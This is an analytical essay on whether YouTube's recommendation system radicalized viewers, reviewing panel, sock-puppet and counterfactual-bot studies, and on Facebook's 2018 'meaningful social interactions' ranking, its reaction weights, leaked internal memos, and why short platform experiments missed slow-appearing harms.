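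The critics were right, however, that viewing history strongly affects recommendations. In early 2022, Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023), in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, had automated accounts watch only children's channels. Children's videos rose from about 6% of the homepage to about 58%, and most of the increase came within the first three videos watched. An account with no history therefore gets recommendations that hardly any regular viewer would see. But Ledwich and Zaitsev would not necessarily have got the opposite result using accounts with a viewing history, because the software might equally have given most people more of the mainstream news they already watched.

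### What people watch and what the software offers

To find out what real people watched, researchers used browsing panels, groups of people who let a company or university record the websites they visit. The largest such study, published by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues in 2021, followed more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that there was "little evidence" that YouTube's algorithm was driving attention to radical content, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm*.

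The same group reviewed the panel evidence in a later paper (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*). On average, people did not watch more radical videos over the months or over the course of a session. Those who watched radical videos also tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they came to YouTube already interested in it.

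*Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) summarizes the 2021 study as finding that most people reached far-right videos through searches, the homepage or other websites rather than through chains of recommendations. But YouTube's software also chooses the videos on the homepage. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8.5% of the panel's views of extreme videos came from the homepage and 31.8% from video recommendations. Together these account for about 40% of the views, a large share for a system said to drive little attention. This doesn't show that the recommendations changed anyone's tastes, since some of these people would have searched for the videos if YouTube hadn't offered them.

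A smaller panel study in 2020 also recorded what YouTube recommended to participants. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) combined this record with a survey of participants' attitudes, including racial resentment and hostility towards women. According to Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023), only 6% of the 1,181 participants watched extremist videos, and most of these viewers had subscribed to extremist channels. People who did not subscribe to such channels seldom received recommendations for them and seldom clicked on the ones they received.

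These results make it unlikely that YouTube was leading large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremist channels in 2020. However, 6% of the panel is only about 70 people, and most of them could have started watching these channels before the study began. In the 2020 data, someone who subscribed to a white nationalist channel in 2016 because YouTube recommended it would look the same as someone who sought it out because they already held its views.

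Haroon and colleagues replaced human viewers with 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers that imitate people. Each watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one of five political categories ranging from left to right. None logged in, but YouTube could still use cookies to tailor its recommendations to what they had watched.

The researchers estimated each video's slant from the Twitter users who shared it. They counted how many well-known liberal accounts (L) and conservative accounts (C) those users followed:

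slant = (C − L) ÷ (C + L)

The result runs from −1 for an entirely liberal audience to +1 for an entirely conservative one. After training, the median video on the homepage had a slant of −0.25 for the left-wing puppets, −0.04 for the centrist ones and 0.29 for the right-wing ones. YouTube had clearly tailored the homepage to the puppets' politics but had not filled it with the most partisan videos available.

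Each puppet then started from a new video and followed YouTube's top recommendation up to 20 times. The starting videos came equally from the five categories, so a fifth were right-wing. After 20 steps, right-wing videos made up about 27% of what the right-wing puppets saw, 1.37 times the starting share. Those videos were also slightly more partisan, with their average slant rising from 0.78 to 0.83. The average slant of the left-wing videos that left-wing puppets saw went from −0.80 to −0.86.

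Haroon and colleagues called this radicalization, a strong word for a shift of about 0.05 on a scale two units wide. A high score means that a video's audience on Twitter is one-sided, and an ordinary campaign speech could get one. The training was also unusual, since hardly anyone watches 100 videos in a row from the same part of the political spectrum. Most of the difference between the right-wing and centrist puppets' recommendations disappeared when the researchers started the right-wing puppets on a centrist video instead of a right-wing one.

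Panels record what people watch when they are free to ignore the recommendations, while sock puppets record what YouTube recommends to someone with a given history who accepts every suggestion. Both kinds of study could be right if YouTube offered partisan viewers more and more partisan videos and most of those viewers ignored them.

In a 2022 study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Further results on YouTube radicalization* (2022), Megan Brown and colleagues asked real users to log in to their own accounts, start from an assigned video and click through 20 sets of recommendations. They found that YouTube pushed people into ideological echo chambers, but mild ones. According to a later literature review by Liu, Baum and colleagues, Brown's group also found that the recommendations leaned slightly to the right of centre whatever the user's politics.

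*Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* also gave its test accounts a viewing history, and compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. It found that, of the three, only YouTube promoted extreme content.

Studies also define a "rabbit hole" differently. Chen and colleagues wrote a set of rules for what counted as one. Brown told the journalist Julia Angwin that her team had used a cut-off based on the most extreme 5% of videos at each end of the political range. A team that sets a stricter test will find fewer rabbit holes in the same recommendations. *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2023) warns that practical choices, such as whether to pay for logged-in accounts, can also affect the results.

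### Bots that copy real viewers

None of these designs can show what the recommender caused, because none compares real users with accounts that follow only its recommendations. Panel studies have no such accounts, and sock-puppet studies have no real users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran an experiment that included both, using what they called counterfactual bots.

The researchers began with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, which the ratings company Nielsen had collected on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. From those who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they drew 24,871 sequences of 120 videos each. About 66% of these sequences were almost entirely centrist, and only about 1% were mostly far-right. A random sample would have included hardly any far-right viewers, so they deliberately chose 93 far-right sequences and 32 centrist ones, for a total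 of 125 "focal users" to copy.

In early 2023, they set up four bots for each focal user. Each bot was logged in to its own Google account with the history wiped, and watched the first 60 videos of the user's sequence in order, so that YouTube had the same viewing history for all four.

The four bots then chose videos in different ways. One watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always played the video at the top of the sidebar, the list of suggestions beside the current video. A third picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this between two and three times per person on average, because YouTube doesn't give identical recommendations even to identical accounts.

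They gave every video the political score of its channel, with zero as the average and positive numbers for the right. The result they wanted was a simple difference:

gap = score of the videos the person chose − score of the videos the recommender chose

For right-wing viewers, the gap was positive for all three kinds of recommendation, so the recommender was not pulling them further right than they would have gone anyway. The bots that picked from the homepage moved furthest towards the centre. For centrist viewers, the gap was small.

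The gap was larger for people with more far-right videos in their history. For the bot that played the top suggestion, each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap. Twenty such videos would add about 0.06, which is substantial given that the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.08. The gap did not widen or narrow as the bots watched more videos, so there was no sign of a gradual shift towards more extreme content over 60 videos.

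The team also looked at people who had watched several far-right videos in quick succession. Earlier work had shown that such people go on to watch more of them, possibly because the recommendation software overreacted to the burst. Bots that followed the recommendations after a burst did not go on to watch more far-right videos, but the real people did, so the burst seems to have reflected what they already wanted.

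In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and they lasted longer if the bot had watched 120 far-right videos before the switch.

This is the best evidence so far about what the recommender causes, but it can't show what the same person would have watched on a site with no recommender, or with one built to increase something other than engagement. The "user" bot replays videos that a real person watched, and YouTube may have recommended many of them at the time. The experiment therefore compares a person choosing with the recommender's help to the recommender choosing alone.

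The bots also picked videos at random. If one suggestion in 30 is a white nationalist video, a bot will play it about once in every 30 choices, but a person curious about white nationalism may click on it whenever it appears. A recommender's suggestions can therefore be more moderate than a viewer's own choices and still supply most of the extreme videos that viewer watches.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also acknowledge that their records covered only desktop computers, that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and that the scores applied to whole channels, so a moderate video on a far-right channel counted as far-right. These limits could have changed the size of the gap, though it is hard to see why they would have reversed it. A separate test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

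### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Studies that use bots can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions. To test this, Liu, Baum and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. They reported three experiments with 7,851 people in a 2023 preprint, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2025.

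Participants first answered questions about their views. A week later, they watched up to five videos. The first was chosen for them, and they picked each of the others from four recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two recommenders. The balanced one offered equal numbers of videos from each side, while the slanted one mostly offered videos that agreed with the one just watched. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. They then answered the questions again.

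The slanted recommender changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed. It had little effect on their opinions about the policy, their trust in the media or their feelings towards the other party.

YouTube had already changed its system before the experiment, but Liu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by making their recommender more one-sided than the real one. If a recommender that slanted has almost no effect in one sitting, a milder one probably has little effect either. But critics of YouTube had described a process that took months or years. Liu and colleagues say that their results do not rule out YouTube being a radicalizing force, because they did not test long exposure or effects on especially susceptible people. The experiment also dealt with subjects such as the minimum wage, which are much less extreme than Holocaust denial.

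More recent research examines what YouTube encourages people to make as well as watch. Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips argued in 2019 that radical content on YouTube grew because an audience already wanted it and creators learned to meet the demand. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) takes up this idea, treating extremism as the product of both viewers' habits and the kinds of video that platforms reward.

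The bot experiment can test how the software ranks existing videos, but not whether the ranking affected which videos people made. If paying creators for attention led to more conspiracy videos between 2012 and 2018, the extra videos would be available to every bot, whichever rule it followed, so comparing the bots would not reveal the effect.

### Whether the rabbit hole was a myth

By 2024, many people had concluded that the rabbit hole never existed. The University of Pennsylvania announced the bot experiment under the headline *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*. In that article, Reissman and Gardiner report that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect, but they leave out that the finding applies only to the system after 2019, a limit that appears in the paper's abstract. Hosseinmardi and colleagues write that YouTube's 2019 changes might explain part of the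 difference between their results and the earlier claims, and that testing this would mean recreating the old YouTube, which they believe is impossible.

Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) does raise the objection. It answers "Perhaps", then argues that the studies show how YouTube works now. That is fair, but studies done after YouTube changed its system can't settle a dispute about what it did under the objective it adopted in 2012.

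For the years before the correction, the evidence is a good deal thinner:

- O'Callaghan and colleagues recorded suggestions beside far-right videos in 2012 and 2013, without viewing histories.
- Chaslot's program sampled recommendations from 2016, and Farid's team was counting conspiracy recommendations by late 2018. Neither could observe what viewers did with them.
- Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced commenters back to 2006, but their recommendations all came from 2019.
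- The large browsing panel covered 2016 to 2019 and recorded what people watched, but not what YouTube had offered them.

The panel is the strongest evidence on this list against the idea that YouTube turned large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists. If it had, viewing of radical videos should have grown as people spent more time on the site, and on average it didn't. But that is only an average, and the panel began nearly four years after the switch to watch time.

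The 70% cut that YouTube reported in 2019 is evidence that its recommendations had been exposing people to borderline videos, but not that those videos turned viewers into extremists.

"Myth" is a reasonable word for the strongest claim, that YouTube's software steadily pulled typical viewers towards extremism. It is too strong a word for the claim that, before 2019, YouTube helped some people find extremist channels they would otherwise have missed, because no published study can confirm or rule that out.

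The bot experiment was published in February 2024, nearly twelve years after YouTube began ranking by watch time, and it tested a system that the company had changed since 2012. There is still no outside evidence that can show what effects the system of 2012 to 2018 caused.

Outsiders probably can't reconstruct YouTube's old recommendations now. They could build a new recommender from the YouTube engineers' 2016 paper, but they would lack the viewing records that trained the old one and the many videos and channels that have since disappeared. They can still reanalyse the old panel data and comments to learn more about who watched what, but this would reveal little about what YouTube recommended.

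Unlike outside researchers, YouTube could check whether the people given the new ranking in its 2012 experiments saw more extreme videos, if it kept a record of which videos each group saw. The internal tests it described to the *New York Times* but would not share may be the closest thing to direct evidence about the earlier system.

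## 2017 to 2020: Facebook ranks by meaningful social interactions

The public knows much more about Facebook's internal research than about YouTube's because Frances Haugen leaked Facebook documents in 2021. Many of them concern meaningful social interactions (MSI), the measure Facebook set as its News Feed goal for 2018. An employee questioned the formula before Facebook used it, and data scientists recorded the first signs of harm within months of the launch.

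### Two reasons for the change

In December 2017, Facebook published *Hard Questions*, a review of research on social media and well-being by two of its own staff. Ginsberg and Burke (2017) concluded that the effect depends on how people use a site. Those who scroll without responding tend to feel worse afterwards, while those who exchange messages and comments with friends tend to feel better. In one experiment, students at the University of Michigan who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it.

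This research supported a narrower change than the one Facebook made. The benefits came from talking one-to-one with others, especially close friends, and broadcasting status updates was not enough. The review cited no evidence that anyone gains from arguing with strangers in the comments on a news article. One of its studies found that people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

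Mark Zuckerberg announced the change on January 11, 2018, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the software would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and show those higher, leaving less room for posts from publishers and businesses. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. But his examples of posts that would do well included news articles and videos that prompted a lot of discussion.

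Staff inside the company gave another reason. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, September 2021) that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. Original posts, such as a few lines and a photograph about a dog's death, had been declining for years. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. According to a data scientist's 2020 memo, they never fully worked out why the numbers had fallen, but concluded that professional video and other published material had probably crowded out posts by ordinary people.

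The two motives were compatible. As an employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But the motives called for different tests of success, because more comments would show that Facebook had reversed its decline, but not that its users felt better.

### A formula in little over a month

Facebook chose the new goal in November 2017 and had the first version of the formula ready by the end of the year. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that someone at the company asked in an internal note of December 21 how "rigorous research and science" could settle the value of a like or a comment "in a little over one month".

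Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was responding than about the kind of response. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the person who reshared the post and that person's friends.

The team also used experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments. Staff predicted from the results how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of response. The weights therefore reflected both what people said they valued and what would get them to post more, which was the company's internal motive.

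Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys seemed quite limited, because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that it had done significant research and had tested three strengths of the formula on some users before the launch. It also denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying it had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

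For the first half of 2018, the points were as follows:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(The published accounts disagree about replies to event invitations. Metz gives 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz give five for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP.)

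A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. "Nice!" was too short, but the supportive "I hope you feel better" and the hostile "You should be ashamed of yourself" both counted. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video.

Facebook then multiplied the total by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people. The number was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

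Take two invented posts, ignoring the multipliers at first. A wedding photograph gets 200 likes and five significant comments:

200 × 1 + 5 × 30 = 350 points

A post about gun laws gets 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 30 significant comments:

20 × 1 + 40 × 5 + 30 × 30 = 1,120 points

The post about gun laws scores more than three times as much, although fewer than half as many people may have responded to it. Most of its points, 900, come from the comments, which count the same whether people are agreeing or insulting each other.

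The multipliers could change this result. If only strangers responded to the post about gun laws, it would score 336, slightly less than the photograph, assuming responses from friends count in full. But the multipliers did not lower the score of a post that started arguments among friends and relatives.

These points measured success after people had responded, so the software had to predict responses in order to rank a post. Facebook (2021) confirmed in a post by its engineers that News Feed used the usual weighted sum of predicted probabilities. If the weights matched the points, a 1% chance of a significant comment would count as much as a 30% chance of a like. A post could rank high in the feeds of many people who would never comment on it.

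### What Facebook saw in the first year

By Facebook's own measures, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 found that ranking by meaningful social interactions (MSI) had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. One memo found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and that users found them more meaningful.

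The reports conflict on whether people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had said they would. Hagey and Horwitz say they did. Metz quotes a research note from November 2019 saying that in 2018 MSI increased both revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. Both accounts could be right if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, but if the note is right, Facebook sacrificed little by making the change.

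Facebook acted quickly when the new objective reduced use of the site. In April 2018, it found that MSI was reducing the number of people who used Facebook daily on Android phones in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it used a different balance that included more video.

In late 2017, an employee had already asked on an internal message board whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would favour controversial posts. In the employee's example, quoted in a news report carried by Canal Meio, a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes from friends, while one headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would get angry-face reactions and be shown to more people. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company was working hard not to promote engagement bait.

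The question was a prediction, since no one had yet used the formula. The first known evidence came in the summer of 2018, when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. The detection delay was therefore about six months, compared with about three years at YouTube. The public first learned of the surveys from the Wall Street Journal in September 2021, a disclosure delay of about three years.

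The surveys are a weak first sign because Hagey and Horwitz do not say how many people complained or whether users on the old ranking were happier. Facebook was able to make that comparison, since Cameron and colleagues list a document about surveying a holdout from 2018.

That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that MSI ranking was not rewarding meaningful interactions. He pointed to the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters criticized BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

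Peretti had a commercial interest in getting the ranking changed. BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook traffic, and its overall traffic fell 13% from the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018. His complaint is more credible than a general complaint about lost readers, because he was criticizing his own company's successes. But one popular post can't show that the ranking made it popular, and BuzzFeed had been publishing lists that invited argument long before 2018.

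Facebook's researchers checked his claim. A memo from November 2018, titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. The author warned that some publishers would take advantage of this, and compared the company's approach with feeding people fast food. A colleague wrote underneath, "Definitely not the results we want", according to a Washington Post article reposted as *Right Wing Vs Left Wing Facebook Feeds* (2022).

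The memo showed a correlation across publishers, which Peretti could not do, but it didn't show that MSI caused the correlation. A report of a terrible crime will attract both clicks and angry comments under almost any ranking. To show that the new formula had made things worse, the researchers would have needed the same figures from 2017, or from users still on the old ranking.

In 2019, Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which worked on political content, warned that the company was "creating perverse incentives" for the news business. Its chart showed that opinion-heavy sites such as Breitbart and the Daily Wire got more clicks per employee than the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*. This is weak evidence about the effect of ranking, because it takes fewer people to comment on other outlets' reporting than to do the reporting. Breitbart had also lost 46% of its traffic in the first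 half of 2018, far more than BuzzFeed, so the ranking change didn't simply reward partisan sites.

### What political parties told the company

The best-known memo, dated April 1, 2019, is by two Facebook researchers who had been talking to political parties in Europe. Several parties told them that the 2018 change had altered politics for the worse. The parties said engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen sharply, so they were publishing far more attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and said the algorithm was the reason. Spanish parties said they had learned that "harsh attacks on their opponents" got the most engagement.

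Parties also told Facebook that the change was leading them into "more extreme policy positions", according to the report quoted in CBS News' *European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them to take more*. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in India and Taiwan.

This evidence came from interviews, and the 80% figure was the party's own estimate. A party that has chosen to attack its opponents has a reason to blame Facebook for that choice. But the parties were admitting to behaviour that made them look bad, and rivals from several countries gave much the same account.

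A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) compared the complaints with public data. Dominik Batorski, whose company Sotrender analyses social media, examined posts by the main Polish parties. He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before. This is consistent with a change in the incentive.

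The parties' own behaviour fits this account less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, turned more negative in 2015, the year it lost elections and before Facebook changed its formula. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook's report did not name the party it described, so it may be neither of these. Batorski also looked only at official pages, while much of the parties' online fighting took place on pages with no formal link to them.

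American data are equally hard to interpret. A 2022 study found that local Republican parties' posts got about twice as many shares in total as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that the researchers thought Facebook's ranking might be responsible but said it was difficult to know. The shift towards Republican posts began in late 2018, most of a year after Facebook adopted MSI.

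Angry reactions had also been growing more common before the change. Pew Research Center found that "angry" made up 2% of reactions to posts by members of Congress before the 2016 election and 6% from then until the end of 2017. MSI can't have caused that rise, although Facebook was already giving extra weight to reactions in 2017.

### Reshares and downstream MSI

In April 2019, the same month as the report on the parties, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which are posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the person who wrote them. For example, if Ben reshares a post by his friend Ana, it is a deep reshare when it reaches Ben's friend Carla, who has no connection to Ana. The data scientist argued that harmful posts could go viral this way before Facebook could catch them. Other internal memos found that misinformation and violent content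 were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

Staff later concentrated on one part of the ranking, which they called downstream MSI. It raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Suppose Ben is equally likely to respond to two posts, but one is more likely to start an argument among the people who see it after he shares it. Downstream MSI would put that post higher in his feed. Facebook had presented the formula as a way to bring friends together, but it chose posts partly for their effect on people the user might never have met.

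In early tests, lowering downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020, about two years after users first complained.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend it to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

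This is one employee's record of a meeting, and it describes a condition, which is milder than a flat refusal. But the condition was hard to meet. Stepanov's colleagues thought the MSI measure was misleading the company. A change that prevents hostile arguments also removes the comments in them, which were worth up to 30 points each, so the more arguments it prevents, the more it is likely to lower MSI.

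Because the fix covered only civic and health posts, it also worked only where Facebook's software could recognize them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a later memo probably from March 2021, said that the software missed many of these posts in countries at risk of violence. The memo described a month-long test planned for most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. For all posts, the team would remove the part of downstream MSI that predicted shares. It would separately test slowing or demoting posts that were spreading through reshares. Each change would affect 1% of users, with another 1% as a comparison group. The team would measure inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as the effect on MSI and site visits.

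In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the disadvantages of relying on engagement for subjects such as politics had come to outweigh the benefits. Stepanov had proposed a similar change to Zuckerberg nearly a year and a half earlier.

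Fear of losing engagement doesn't explain every delay. Time describes a proposal to limit pages that relied on "manufactured virality", in which reshares of unoriginal content attracted a large audience. These pages accounted for nearly two-thirds of misinformation from Facebook pages but less than a fifth of views. Staff told Zuckerberg that limiting them would not make people log in or like other content less often. By their account, he still appeared to discourage further research.

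Staff also worried about accusations of political bias. In 2019, they discussed dropping two controls, one on accounts that posted very frequently and another on articles that people shared without reading. According to company studies, extreme sites, especially far-right ones, would gain traffic without the controls. Staff warned in an internal analysis that conservative publishers could then accuse Facebook of having suppressed them. Facebook eventually removed the second control and kept the first.

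### The weight of an angry face

Facebook introduced five alternatives to the like in February 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced how much each one counted in ranking. Engineers reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and so showed a stronger response. In 2017, the company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes", but they counted five times as much.

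| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, before the September overhaul | 1.5 |
| From around October 1, 2020 | 0 |

Until the last of these changes, the ranking gave all reactions the same weight. Zuckerberg once told a user who wanted a dislike button, "You can use the angry face." In December 2019, a researcher pointed out that following this advice would cause the software to show people more of what they disliked.

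By then, Facebook had evidence that the reactions differed. In April 2019, an employee wrote about collecting evidence that politicians were "weaponizing" anger, and the company introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. A study that November found that angry, haha and wow were more common on political and health posts containing misinformation or other low-quality material than on other posts about those subjects.

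Staff proposed cutting the value of these reactions to that of a like or to zero, and later suggested keeping love and sad at four. Facebook nearly adopted the change worldwide but rejected it at the last minute. In January 2020, it decided to cut all the reactions equally. One researcher explained that "the voice of caution won out" because the company didn't want to judge the value of different emotions.

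That was a reasonable worry. Employees called anger a "core human emotion" and noted that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that made people angry. But giving all the reactions the same high weight was also a judgment, and Facebook made it before studying how the reactions differed.

In July 2020, staff asked the communications department whether a value of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public, and settled on 0. Under the overhaul approved that September, love and the newer "care" reaction counted as two likes, and haha and wow as one. (Merrill and Oremus give sad a value of two, while the report carried by Canal Meio gives it one.)

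Company data scientists then found that users were seeing less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active as before. This suggests that Facebook could have made the cut years earlier with little loss of activity. It is weaker evidence about anger in particular, because the overhaul changed several things at once. For example, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

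The angry reaction may have received more blame than it deserved. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the Washington Post for concentrating on one emoji when the extra weight applied to all five. People were clicking "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so love added about 26 times as many points. Angry reactions clustered on certain kinds of post, so their effect on political news could have been much larger than their share of the total. But in the gun-law example, giving angry reactions no weight only lowers the post's score from 1,120 to 920, and its comments still put it far ahead of the wedding photograph.

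Another flaw weakened Facebook's efforts to demote harmful posts. The average post had a ranking score of a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Even if Facebook halved such a score because the post seemed harmful, the post would still appear at the top of the feed. Live videos could get up to 600 times the normal weight, which helped several low-quality ones spread extremely fast. Facebook cut that limit to 60 after the Capitol riot of January 2021, as part of the temporary emergency changes, called break-glass measures, that it made to the feed around the 2020 election.

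### Facebook's defence and the limits of the memos

When the Wall Street Journal published its report, Facebook responded, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." The company argued that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing since long before social media existed. In a fuller statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, it said research showed that engaging with friends and family on Facebook was better for people's well-being than the alternative. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, later said that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever the site was popular, and that this wasn't happening.

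These are good arguments against blaming Facebook for political division as a whole. The memos claimed only that the formula rewarded hostile and sensational posts and that publishers and parties were responding to the reward. Both points can be true even if the divisions began decades ago and polarization is falling in some countries for other reasons.

Zuckerberg replied that it was "deeply illogical" to say that Facebook pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. That is evidence against a deliberate plan to promote anger, but the memos don't allege one. They describe a company that tried to increase comments and ended up increasing arguments as well. Backstrom said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that this was why Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

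The memos are also a selection, since a whistleblower concerned about harm had more reason to copy a memo about outrage than a routine report that a launch had gone well. Gizmodo, which published some of the documents, withheld two parts of a series explaining the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information. Most people know the rest through newspapers, which had their own interests. They competed with Facebook for advertising and had lost traffic because of the change they were reporting on, and the Wall Street Journal's owner had a deal to supply Facebook with news. Reason (2021) objected that the news media were just as keen to profit from people's attention.

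A leaked memo that records what Facebook tested or how much weight it gave a reaction is good evidence of those facts, even if hundreds of positive memos never leaked. Because the leaked memos are a selection, it is much harder to judge from them how common the problems were, or whether most staff agreed that MSI had caused them.

The ranking memos also don't show that the feed made people dislike their political opponents more. They mostly deal with what people posted, clicked on and commented on. One employee wrote in a comment under the April 2019 report on European parties that they had seen their mother become polarized.

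## What the companies' short experiments could not detect

YouTube and Facebook both tested their new objectives, watch time and meaningful social interactions (MSI), and the results looked good by the companies' own measures. But a ranking change can pass such tests and still do harm. The test may end before the harm appears, or it may measure success by the same quantity engineers built the ranking to increase. Publishers may adapt in ways that affect both test groups, and users in one group may influence users in the other. Harm to a small number of people may also be hard to see in an average.

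### Effects that appear after the test ends

Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. Suppose, in an invented example, that a new ranking raises engagement by 1.0% immediately but slowly puts people off, which costs 0.05 percentage points a week:

effect after t weeks = 1.0 − 0.05 × t

At the end of a two-week test, engagement is 0.9% higher than under the old ranking, so the company launches the change. The gain is gone by week 20, and after a year engagement is 1.6% lower than it would have been under the old ranking. Averaged over the whole year, it is 0.3% lower.

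The engineers would have had trouble spotting the decline during the test, because the effect fell by only 0.1 points in two weeks. If the test had a margin of error of 0.2 points, they could not have reliably distinguished a drop that small from no change.

Something similar happened at Facebook, which gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality posts, such as clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A test that ended after a month would have favoured removing the ranking terms.

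The same thing happened when YouTube demoted tabloid videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but it eventually rose, as Goodrow reported. If YouTube had judged the change by watch time alone then, it would have abandoned the demotion.

There is therefore evidence from both companies that adding or removing quality controls affected activity slowly. But neither company has published a long test showing that its change of objective eventually drove people away. Long tests of engagement ranking in general suggest the opposite, because users whom several platforms kept on roughly chronological feeds stayed less active for months or years than users with engagement-ranked feeds. If YouTube or Facebook had run its tests for longer but still measured only activity, it might well have made the same decision.

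### Judging a ranking by its own objective

When engineers build software to increase watch time and then judge it by watch time, they can learn whether it succeeds but not whether watch time is a good proxy for what viewers want, however long the test runs. YouTube's published account of its 2012 experiments has this problem.

Facebook's record is more mixed. In 2020 Zuckerberg wouldn't extend the fix for downstream MSI if it materially reduced MSI, the objective the fix was meant to correct. But in 2018 Facebook had surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the new ranking with a group it had kept on the old one for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. In another test that year, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%.

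These results are evidence against the idea that MSI made the typical user unhappy in its first months. They also make the summer 2018 surveys weaker evidence of harm, because people still on the old ranking may have been complaining about their feeds too.

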